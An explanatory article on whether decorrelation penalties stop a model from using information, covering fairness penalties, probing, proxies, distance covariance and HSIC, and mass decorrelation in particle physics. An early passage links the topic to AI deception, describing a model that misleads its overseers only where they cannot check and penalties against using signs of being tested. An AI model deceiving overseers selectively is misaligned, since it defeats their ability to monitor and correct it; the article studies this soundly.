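# Can decorrelation penalties stop a model from using an information source?

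## What does it mean for a model to use an information source?

A decorrelation penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training objective that minimizes the statistical dependence between the model's outputs or internal states and a chosen piece of information. Most of the research on these penalties comes from fair machine learning, which tries to keep hiring, lending and medical models from depending on a person's gender or race. Developers can use the same technique for anything else they want a model to ignore, including signs that somebody is testing it. A model can still rely on the information after a penalty has removed the statistical dependence.

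### Training with a penalty

A model receives an input X, such as a job application, and produces a prediction Ŷ of a label Y, such as whether the applicant will do well in the job. Training changes the model's numerical weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the known labels. The attribute A is the information the developers don't want the model to use.

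A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers that one layer computes and passes to the next form a representation, H. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the last step of a typical network, in which a prediction layer multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds up the results to produce Ŷ.

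With a penalty on the output, training minimises a sum:

total loss = task loss(Ŷ, Y) + λ · dependence(Ŷ, A)

A simple choice for the dependence term is the squared covariance of Ŷ and A over a batch of training examples. When the weight λ is 0, training proceeds as usual, and as λ grows, training gives up more accuracy to lower the dependence. The penalty constrains a statistic over many people, not how the model computes Ŷ, so any internal computation that produces the right statistic satisfies it.

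Developers can apply the penalty in several places. A penalty on the output pushes predictions to be independent of A. If A is gender, for example, this means pushing the model to give men and women positive predictions at the same rate, a condition called demographic parity. A penalty on the representation H is meant to prevent a second classifier from recovering A from H. Developers can also penalize a visible sign of use, which people read as evidence of reliance. One example is attention, the weights a language model gives to each word of its input.

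This question matters for deception because a model that misleads its overseers only where they cannot catch it must use information about what they can check. A penalty would prevent this selective deception if it stopped the model from using that information, but not if it only hid the model's dependence on it.

### Correlating, encoding and using

A model's output correlates with A if its average prediction differs between groups. Its representation encodes A if someone can recover A from H. The model uses A if changing A, or the parts of the input that carry it, would change the output through that information. Two tiny models show why people should not infer one of these facts from another, as they often do.

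Let A be 0 or 1, let B be a fair coin toss recorded in the input, and let the model output Ŷ = A xor B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | Ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the people with A = 0 receive a prediction of 1, and so do half of those with A = 1. Ŷ is therefore independent of A, and demographic parity holds exactly. The output penalty is already zero, so minimizing it doesn't require any change to the model. Yet changing A while holding B fixed reverses the prediction for every person.

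*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) gives a less artificial version. A bank infers race from zip codes and favours white applicants. To mask the pattern, it also makes offers to people who expressed little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. Race and loan offers then show no association, although the bank still uses inferred race to decide who gets an offer.

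Suppose a model accepts every applicant with a skill score above 70 and uses no other information. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other score above 70, the model's prediction Ŷ correlates with group membership A. But changing an applicant's group without changing the score would not change the prediction. An output penalty would still penalize the model for this correlation, even though the model doesn't use A.

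The skill example depends on what "changing A" means. Group membership may affect schooling, and schooling may affect skill, so a person born into the other group might have had a different skill score. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes influence, where one feature changes and all other inputs stay fixed, from total effect, where the features downstream of it change too. Neither implies the other. If a model adds two features, and raising the first lowers the second by the same amount, the first has influence but no total effect. A feature that the model never reads has no influence, but it can still have a total effect if it determines another feature that the model responds to.

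Encoding is what probes measure. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's representation while the model itself stays fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual form, which for an attribute A reads

Â = g(W·H + b)

where W and b are weights that the probe learns and g turns the raw score into a prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) walks through an example with an English–French translation model. To find out whether its first hidden layer carries the language of the input, a researcher feeds that layer's numbers to a probe, which at first guesses at random. Each error adjusts the probe's weights, and the process repeats until the error settles. If the layer held no information about the language, the error would stay high.

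A successful probe shows that a model's representation contains the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether it also shows that the task required the information. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the encoders on new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. They did no better than 83 percent on encoders trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent. These networks were small by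 current standards, but the experiment shows that a representation can keep information the task does not require.

Glocker and colleagues explain geometrically how this happens, using points on a plane that differ in colour and shape. A classifier needs both coordinates to separate the colours, and both with different weights to separate the shapes. Fitting new weights to the colour classifier's coordinates therefore sorts the shapes perfectly, though shape plays no part in sorting the colours. The same holds for a common audit of medical models, in which researchers freeze a disease detector, replace its prediction layer and train the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues compare the audit to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. However, the audit is only certain to detect information that the model's last layer uses. In the xor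 model, an early layer can combine A with B and pass on only the result. No classifier can then recover A from the final representation, although the model used it.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish that it uses a piece of information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers split a model's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each state by a few active features out of many. They then ranked the features both by how well they matched a probe and by how strongly the output responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped the model's output substantially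 more often than removing equally many features that mattered only to the probe. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable one component of a network, later components can partly make up for it, so a small effect may understate how much the intact model relied on what they removed.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

One remedy is to leave A out of the input. Tschantz calls this blindness and notes that few researchers favour it, because a model can reconstruct A from the remaining features. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which A can be partly or wholly inferred. For example, zip code can reveal race, and hair length can reveal gender.

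Linear regression shows why ordinary training seeks proxies out. Suppose that Y = βA + noise, and that the developers delete A but keep a feature Z that correlates with it and has no other connection to Y. The best linear prediction of Y from Z then has the slope

β · Cov(A, Z) / Var(Z)

which is nonzero whenever A matters and Z correlates with A. With many features in place of Z, the fitted model is β times the best linear guess of A that those features allow. Nobody told the regression to reconstruct A. Doing so lowers the loss, and econometricians have long known the effect as omitted variable bias.

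Removing the suspicious features as well does not help much. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, observes that if the law forbade a bank to use zip codes, or attendance at a women's college, the algorithm would find other traits that track race and sex, perhaps slightly less well. Some proxies also exist only as combinations of features. In Tschantz's example, the language a family speaks at home is much better evidence of whether its members are immigrants when one also knows which country the home is in. According to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), removing a proxy is enough if no causal path runs from it to any feature that the model still receives. With real data, one can rarely be sure that this condition holds.

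An image may have no separate feature to delete. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks could tell patients' race from chest X-rays. Among patients with similar body-mass index, the networks' area under the curve was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55. On mammograms, the networks reached 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a model given the patient's age and tissue density. The obvious physical differences account for little of the networks' performance, so a developer would not know what to remove from the images.

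### When does a correlated trait count as a proxy?

Almost any two interesting variables correlate a little, so nearly everything is a proxy if the definition requires only correlation. Tschantz surveyed definitions of "proxy" in law and computer science and broke them down into seven relations. The table gives an example of each, using a lender whose model uses zip codes.

| Relation | In the lending example |
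|---|---|
| Capacity | Zip code predicts race |
| Proxy use | Zip code helps determine the credit score |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | Using zip code causes that difference |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses zip code because it predicts race |
| Substitution | The model uses zip code because it cannot use race |

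Tschantz finds no subset of these that is clearly necessary and sufficient; the more of them hold, and the more strongly, the better the word fits. The list still helps classify penalties. A penalty on the output measures only bottom-line impact, so the bank with the masked rule passes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) likewise argues that capacity alone is not discrimination, and suggests that in a simple linear model one can judge use from the proxy's coefficient.

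Requiring both capacity and use still counts too many features as proxies. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia should rely on it, but it would be odd to say that the model uses the test as a proxy for race. One way to separate such cases is to train the model with and without A and see whether it relies less on the suspect feature when A is available. This method fails when two features predict the label equally well. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when trained on both and 1 when trained on only one, so an auditor would conclude that each is a proxy for the other.

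Datta and colleagues look inside the model instead. In their definition a model has proxy use of A if some intermediate step in its computation is strongly associated with A and also influences the output. They measure the association between a step's result S and the attribute by

d(S, A) = 1 − [H(S|A) + H(A|S)] / H(S, A)

where H, in this formula only, stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. The measure is 0 for independent variables and 1 when each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the step's result for one person is replaced by its result for another drawn at random.

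Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of use based only on input–output behaviour can meet four modest requirements: (1) a model uses an attribute that directly influences its output, (2) replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it does not change whether the model uses it, (3) inputs that the model ignores are irrelevant, and (4) a model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute does not use it. For example, suppose P is an exact copy of A in the population, and a model outputs P xor A. Changing A alone flips the output, so the model uses A by the first requirement. If we replace A with its perfect predictor, P, the model outputs P xor P, which is always 0. The second requirement implies that this constant model still uses A, but the third and fourth together imply that it does not. They conclude that one has to examine how the model computes its answer, which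 is difficult for a large neural network.

Philosophers have found the concept just as slippery. Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, asks what it takes for an algorithm that sees only neutral features to be deciding on the basis of a protected one. Statistical correlation is too thin an answer for her, and the intentions of an agent too demanding. She looks to whether discrimination against the group explains why the algorithm selects the people it does. Hellman, who borrows the name "hard proxy problem" from Johnson, sets three kinds of account against test cases:

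- On a statistical account, a trait is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. This fits an insurer whose algorithm notices membership in a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. It misses zip codes in lending, which also track income and wealth.
- On a historical account, past injustice has to explain the connection. This captures the zip codes and misses the Facebook group.
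- On an intentional account, somebody has to choose the trait in order to reach the group. Machine-learning systems would then almost never use proxies.

Hellman thinks all three describe real ways of using the word, and that the descriptive concept gives no basis for choosing between them. She argues that people want to know whether a decision based on the trait should be treated as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes, and both are contested.

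A developer who imposes a decorrelation penalty has already settled the moral question by deciding that the model should ignore A. From here on, "use" therefore has a causal meaning, close to that of Datta and colleagues. A model uses A if information about A affects its output, whether that information enters directly or through proxies. This can happen without any bottom-line impact and without anyone intending it. The sickle-cell model does not use A in this sense because it responds to the allele as evidence about the disease.

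Swapping inputs is not enough to apply the definition, because it can show that a model uses a field without showing what information the model takes from it. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave four language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which one to treat first. Some fields shifted with a hidden group label but did not predict who was sicker, which the models could have learned from the eighty labelled examples they saw. Giving a patient the other group's field values changed the chance that a model chose that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points, so the models were clearly using the fields. The same swap had no effect, on average, on a regression fitted to the same examples. But when the experimenters sorted the values into four categories, the effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 8.6 points with labels from level 1 to level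 4 and about zero with arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information about the group. Sonnet seems to have treated a higher level as greater need. Its choices differed between the groups and relied on fields that encode the group, but there was no sign that it was inferring the group.

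## What does a decorrelation penalty guarantee when it reaches zero, and what does it cost?

A penalty of zero guarantees different things depending on how the developers measure dependence. Some measures reach zero whenever the groups' average predictions match, while others reach zero only when A gives no information about Ŷ. Meeting either condition reduces accuracy if the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other.

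### Penalties that compare averages

The simplest penalty uses the covariance of the attribute and the prediction:

Cov(A, Ŷ) = mean(A · Ŷ) − mean(A) · mean(Ŷ)

Covariance is positive when people with a high A tend to get high predictions and negative when they tend to get low ones. Developers square the covariance so that training pushes both positive and negative values towards zero.

When A is 0 or 1, developers can also penalize the gap between the groups directly. If r₁ and r₀ are the average predictions for people with A = 1 and A = 0, this penalty is

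(r₁ − r₀)²

The two penalties are closely related. Let π be the share of people with A = 1. Then mean(A · Ŷ) is πr₁ and mean(Ŷ) is πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀, and substituting these into the first formula gives

Cov(A, Ŷ) = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)

Both penalties reach zero at the same point, but the squared covariance is a weaker penalty until then. For two groups of equal size, it is one sixteenth of the squared gap. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, it is about one ten-thousandth, so a developer using the covariance penalty needs a far larger λ to close the same gap.

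If Ŷ is also 0 or 1, equal averages mean equal rates of positive predictions, so Ŷ is independent of A. But many models produce a score, and someone applies a cutoff later. Suppose every woman scores 50, while half of the men score 30 and half score 70. Both averages are 50 and the covariance is zero, yet a cutoff of 60 accepts half of the men and none of the women. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about predicted incomes, whose averages can match even when the top 10 percent of earners all have the same gender.

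Covariance can miss even more dependence when A has three or more values. Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, standing for young, middle-aged and old, and let the model output Ŷ = A². The model accepts everyone who is young or old and rejects everyone who is middle-aged. A has mean 0, and so does A · Ŷ, because A³ = A for these three values. The covariance is therefore zero, although A completely determines Ŷ. Covariance measures a straight-line trend, and these predictions fall and then rise by the same amount as A increases. Linear erasure can similarly leave nonlinear dependence on A in a representation.

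### Penalties that reach zero only at independence

Distance covariance detects dependence of any shape. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced it in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007). It compares people in pairs and takes four steps to calculate:

1. For every pair of people, including each person paired with themselves, write down how far apart they are in A and how far apart they are in Ŷ.
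2. Centre the distances in A: from each one, subtract the two people's average distances to everyone, then add the average over all pairs. Do the same for Ŷ.
3. For each pair, multiply the centred distance in A by the centred distance in Ŷ.
4. Average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance.

The table applies this to Ŷ = A², with one person for each value of A.

| Values of A in the pair | Distance in A | Centred | Distance in Ŷ | Centred | Product | Times counted |
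|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 | 2 |

The nine products add up to 72/81, so their average is 8/81, or about 0.1. Rescaling this average gives the distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.56 here. A penalty on distance correlation would therefore push the model away from this rule, while a covariance penalty would not.

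*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) explains why distance covariance detects any dependence between two variables. Every distribution has a characteristic function, a transform that describes it completely. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The squared distance covariance adds up the squared differences between the joint function and that product over all inputs, with positive weights, so it is zero only if the two match everywhere.

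The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, follows the same recipe but starts from similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel scores how alike two values are. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After centring, with K and L as the tables of similarities in Ŷ and in A for n people, the estimate is

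HSIC = (1/n²) · Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. With Gaussian kernels, the population value is zero only at independence. If the kernel simply multiplies the two values, so that k(u, v) = u · v, HSIC equals the squared covariance and has the same blind spots.

Li and colleagues warn that the choice of kernel strongly affects the estimate, and therefore the trained model. For example, if σ is much larger than the spread of the predictions, all pairs look almost equally similar, and the penalty is close to zero however strong the dependence is. A low HSIC therefore means little without knowing the kernel and its settings.

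These guarantees concern the whole population, while training measures the penalty on a sample. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the COMPAS dataset of American defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. They penalized the distance covariance between the predictions and the defendants' gender, ethnicity and age. On new cases, a measure of how much predictions differed between subgroups fell from 0.188 to 0.030, and accuracy fell from 66.3 to 63.2 percent. Statistical tests still rejected independence. Lee and colleagues had chosen a moderate penalty, but a heavier one also left a difference. On validation data, the measure was 0.050 with a penalty weight λ of 10 and 0.021 with a weight of 80.

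### Several attributes at once

A model can be independent of each of two attributes and still depend on the two together. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two independent variables X and Y, both drawn from the standard normal distribution, and a third variable

Z = sgn(XY)

which is 1 when X and Y have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. (Y is a second attribute here, not the task label.) Learning X doesn't help to predict Z, because Y is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The same goes for learning Y alone. But X and Y together determine Z. In 1,000 simulated cases, the estimated squared distance covariance was 0.0003 between Z and X, −0.0005 between Z and Y, and 0.0470 between Z and the pair. (The estimator corrects for bias and can dip slightly below zero.)

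A lender could accept only men over 40 and women under 40. If half of each gender is over 40, men and women get loans at the same rate, and so do older and younger people, but older women and younger men get none. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. To prevent it, Lee and colleagues combine the attributes into one vector and penalize the prediction's dependence on that vector. They also tested a measure that counts dependence among the attributes, such as the link between age and ethnicity in COMPAS. Changing the predictions cannot remove that link, so a penalty based on this measure cannot reach zero.

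The joint penalty works because the developers want the model to ignore both attributes. It does not help with the earlier model Ŷ = A xor B, which has the same structure, if the model is allowed to use B. Making Ŷ independent of the pair (A, B) would prevent the use of A, but it would also prevent any use of B.

### The price of equal prediction rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* how much error a model must make to satisfy demographic parity. Their result holds for every training method and kind of model, and the proof uses only school arithmetic.

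Take a group in which a share p of people have the correct label 1, and suppose the model predicts 1 for a share q of them. Let FP be the share of the group that wrongly gets a 1 and FN the share that wrongly gets a 0. Then

q = p + FP − FN

so the distance |p − q| equals |FP − FN|, which cannot exceed FP + FN, the group's error rate. In other words, if 60 percent of a group should get a 1 and only 40 percent do, the model is wrong about at least 20 percent of the group.

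Parity requires the same q in both groups. If their base rates are p₀ and p₁, the two error rates add up to at least

|p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would repay a loan. The table gives the lowest possible errors for several acceptance rates shared by both groups.

| Acceptance rate q | Error, group with base rate 0.6 | Error, group with base rate 0.3 | Sum |
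|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. A lender that judged every applicant correctly would fail parity by 0.3, whether or not its model used group membership.

Overall accuracy can stay high even when the penalty causes many errors in one group. If the group with the higher base rate makes up 90 percent of applicants, an acceptance rate of 0.6 can give an overall error of only 3 percent. All of those errors are in the smaller group, where the model is wrong about 30 percent of people.

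Approximate parity, which lets the groups' prediction rates differ by some amount, lowers the minimum error. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the allowed difference. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and an allowed difference of 0.1, the minimum sum is 0.2. The minimum is highest when the label is the attribute itself, because the base rates are then 1 and 0. In that case, under exact parity, no model can achieve a lower sum than one that gives everyone the same answer.

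Zhao and Gordon also measured the trade-off on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year; 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did. They trained a network against an adversary, a second network that tried to predict gender from the first network's last hidden layer, and varied the weight of the adversarial penalty.

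| Penalty weight | Gap in prediction rates | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 |

A penalty weight of 5 cut the gap by more than four fifths and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but added 3.5 points of error. Always predicting the lower income would be wrong about 25 percent of the time, so the heaviest penalty removed about half of the network's advantage over that rule.

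Whether lower accuracy is a real loss depends on whether the labels are correct. Li and colleagues assume that historical bias has corrupted them. If they are right, a model that matches the labels less well may be closer to the truth. We can't tell from the bound whether it is, because the bound only covers disagreements with the labels.

### Can one representation be fair for every task?

Developers who penalize the representation H hope for a broader guarantee. If H has exactly the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that takes only H as input predicts 1 at the same rate in both, because processing H can't create a difference between the groups that H lacks. A regulator could then clean the data once and let anyone train on the result.

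Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation provides this guarantee for every population. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If an accepted person and a rejected person belong to the same group, anyone from the other group gets a different decision from one of them, and those two people form the pair. In a population where half of the people are like the accepted person in that pair and half are like the rejected one, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

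This population is extreme, but ordinary changes cause the same problem. Lechner and colleagues point out that applicants differ between universities, between programmes and from year to year, and that a bank's applicants differ between branches. Most papers that report fair representations assume that the designer can see the population on which others will judge fairness. Demographic parity is possible when that population is known and fixed, but a penalty that reached zero in training gives no guarantee for a population with a different mix of people.

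A fixed population does not help with fairness criteria that depend on the correct labels, such as equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups. Suppose two tasks share a population, at least one of them has different base rates in the two groups, and neither simply reverses the other's labels. Lechner and colleagues show that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier built on it. With such a representation, a developer could use each task's labels as predictions for the other. Both sets of predictions would have to satisfy equalized odds, which is possible only if each task has equal base rates in the two groups.

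Fair representations can also become unfair when combined. Lechner and colleagues prove that a classifier can be completely unfair when it sees a set of features plus one more feature, even if no classifier could be unfair using either the set or the extra feature alone. In the xor example, neither A xor B nor the coin toss B reveals anything about A, but together they determine A exactly. A penalty on one set of features therefore does not protect against features that a later user adds.

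### Why physicists decorrelate their classifiers

Decorrelation penalties have worked well in particle physics. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A few jets come from the decay of a heavy particle such as a W boson, and the rest are background. Physicists look for a heavy particle as a bump in the distribution of jet masses. They estimate the background under the bump by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution on either side and extending it across.

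Classifiers help by discarding jets that look like background, but they can ruin this estimate. Algren, Golling and Raine (2023), in *Decorrelation using Optimal Transport*, explain that signal jets cluster around one mass and that a jet's internal structure correlates with its mass. A classifier trained on that structure therefore tends to keep background jets with that mass. The surviving background then has its own bump, an effect called mass sculpting. Deleting the mass from the input fails here too, because neural networks can infer it from subtle combinations of other features (*Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states*, 2025).

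Physicists therefore penalize the dependence between the classifier's score and the jet's mass. They measure this dependence only on background jets, because the estimate relies on those. *DisCo Fever* (Kasieczka and Shih, 2020) used distance correlation as the penalty. This method performed as well as the best adversarial methods and was simpler and more stable to train.

The method suits this aim because the aim is statistical. The estimate is valid if the selection leaves the shape of the background's mass distribution unchanged, however the classifier computes its scores. It would still be valid if the network computed the mass internally and then cancelled its effect on the output.

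The lost accuracy is also easier to accept here. In *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026), a detector without mass decorrelation looked more sensitive, but it sculpted the background and made the estimate unreliable. Algren and colleagues corrected the scores after training instead. The classifier then separated signal from background less well overall but just as well as before among jets of similar mass, so it had lost only the advantage that came from mass.

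Some physicists now remove the correlation from the training data instead. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, trained a classifier on simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, so that it could not recognize the signal by a single mass. The classifier keeps more than half of the jets from Higgs bosons that decay to W bosons while letting through 1 percent of the background.

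### When decorrelation hides an error

Physicists have also proposed decorrelation as a way to reduce uncertainty. They cannot calculate exactly how quarks turn into the particles that a detector records, so they rely on simulation programs such as Pythia and Herwig, which use different approximations. If a classifier performs differently on the two, physicists treat the difference as an estimate of how wrong the simulations might be. A classifier whose output did not depend on the program would appear to have less uncertainty.

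Ghosh and Nachman (2021) tested this idea in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*. They trained one classifier normally and another against an adversary trained to predict from the classifier's score which program, Pythia or Herwig, had produced a jet. With 10 percent of the W boson jets kept, background rejection differed between the two programs by about 40 percent for the normal classifier and about 20 percent for the adversarially trained one, which performed somewhat worse.

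Ghosh and Nachman also had a third program, Sherpa, which they kept out of the training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for both classifiers. A physicist with only the first two programs, as is common, would have concluded that the uncertainty had halved.

A second experiment gave the same result with a continuous quantity. Physicists often calculate a process only approximately and estimate the error by varying an arbitrary parameter, the factorization scale. Adversarial training at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to this scale and roughly halved its overall performance. But the difference between the approximate calculation and a more precise one stayed about the same or grew. Ghosh and Nachman conclude that decorrelation had removed the only means of estimating the error without removing the error. Adding the third program to the training would not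 solve the problem, because some other variation would still be missing.

The penalty on mass succeeds because it removes the dependence that spoils the background estimate. The gap between Pythia and Herwig is only evidence of an error, and training against it makes that evidence less reliable. The same distinction applies to a penalty on the gap between predictions for men and women. Closing the gap achieves equal rates if that is the goal, but if the developers are using the gap to judge whether the model relies on gender, they can no longer do so once the model is trained against it.

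## Does a model with decorrelated outputs stop inferring the attribute?

A model with decorrelated outputs usually still infers the attribute, and a penalty on the output can even make a model start inferring it. If two groups have different base rates, equal predictions require raising some people's scores and lowering others'. This reduces accuracy least when the model can identify each person's group, so training under the penalty favours models that infer the group from proxies.

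### How a penalty makes a proxy useful

An invented example with a linear model shows the whole effect. An employer wants to predict the skill of job applicants from two groups of equal size, A = −1 and A = 1. The model receives two inputs:

S = A + ε, where Var(ε) = 1

P = A + δ, where Var(δ) = 0.25

S is an applicant's measured skill. P is a proxy, such as the hobbies on a CV, that tracks the group closely and is connected to skill only through it. The noise terms ε and δ have mean zero and are independent of A and of each other. The label Y is S itself.

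The model predicts Ŷ = wS + vP. Without a penalty, training sets w to 1 and v to 0, and the squared error is 0. The predictions correlate with A, but the model doesn't use A in the causal sense, because it responds only to skill.

Now suppose the developers require Cov(Ŷ, A) = 0. S and P each have a covariance of 1 with A, so the prediction has a covariance of w + v. This is zero only if v = −w, which gives

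Ŷ = w(S − P) = w(ε − δ)

The prediction then misses the label by A + (1 − w)ε + wδ, and the average squared error is

1 + (1 − w)² + 0.25w²

The error is smallest at w = 0.8, so the best model puts a weight of 0.8 on skill and −0.8 on the proxy. Its error is 1 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 1.2.

If two applicants have the same skill, S = 1, but the first has P = 1 and the second has P = −1, the model predicts 0 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The difference comes entirely from P, which the model ignored before the penalty. A stricter measure of dependence, such as distance covariance or HSIC, would not help. It would also be zero, because the prediction, 0.8(ε − δ), is fully independent of A.

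The same thing happens gradually when the developers add λ · Cov(Ŷ, A)² to the loss instead of demanding a covariance of exactly zero.

| λ | Weight on skill | Weight on proxy | Cov(Ŷ, A) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.36 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.82 | −0.71 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |

Without the proxy, the model could reach zero covariance only by predicting 0 for everyone, with an error of 2. With A itself as an input, it could predict S − A and have an error of 1, the minimum that parity requires in this example. In general, the lowest error is 1 + Var(δ)/(1 + Var(δ)), so it falls towards 1 as the proxy becomes more precise. Under the penalty, then, a feature that contains no information about skill beyond group membership improves the model.

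### The most accurate fair rule uses group-specific thresholds

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use the attribute during training but do not give it to the finished model as an input. Decorrelation penalties are one such method. Developers adopt these methods where the law forbids treating people differently by group, on the theory that a model cannot do so without the attribute as an input.

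Lipton and colleagues first asked which rule would be most accurate if the model could see the attribute. Let p be the probability that an applicant's correct label is 1, given their features and group. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability p and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting instead of rejecting adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. For any fixed acceptance rate in a group, the most accurate rule therefore accepts the group's members with the highest p.

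Any other rule can be improved by swapping two decisions. Suppose a lender accepts an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying and rejects one from the same group with a 70 percent chance. The lender can expect 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 correct decisions out of two. Swapping the decisions would raise that to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 without changing the group's acceptance rate.

The best rule under demographic parity thus has a cutoff for each group and accepts people whose p is above it. The cutoffs generally differ because the groups' distributions of p differ. Compared with a single cutoff of 0.5, this rule changes decisions about people with p near 0.5, since those changes reduce accuracy the least. For example, rejecting someone with p = 0.55 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1. Lipton and colleagues prove the same result for approximate parity. They also show that a rule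 with the same acceptance rates but no access to the attribute is less accurate, unless it makes the same decisions.

A model can make the same decisions if its other inputs fully encode the attribute. Suppose that A = g(X) for some function g. Any rule f(X, A) can then be written as

f(X, g(X))

which takes only X as input. A sufficiently flexible model can learn this function, including the separate cutoffs, without ever receiving A. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less suspect in law than one that reads A directly. They also point out that developers who use these methods have an incentive to add inputs that predict the attribute and not the outcome, as the proxy P does in the example above.

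### Hiring by hair length

In practice, features usually encode the attribute only partly. Lipton and colleagues illustrated this case with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had based hiring decisions only on work experience, and a candidate's chance of being hired passed 50 percent at about ten years. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected past decisions.

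Lipton and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on experience and hair length. It selected candidates by experience, with an accuracy of 0.96, and its hiring rate for women was 26 percent of its rate for men. They then applied a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between predictions and gender. The ratio of women's to men's hiring rates rose to 105 percent, and accuracy fell to 0.74.

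The new classifier reached near-parity by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. An employer could instead have set a separate experience cutoff for each gender and hired the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

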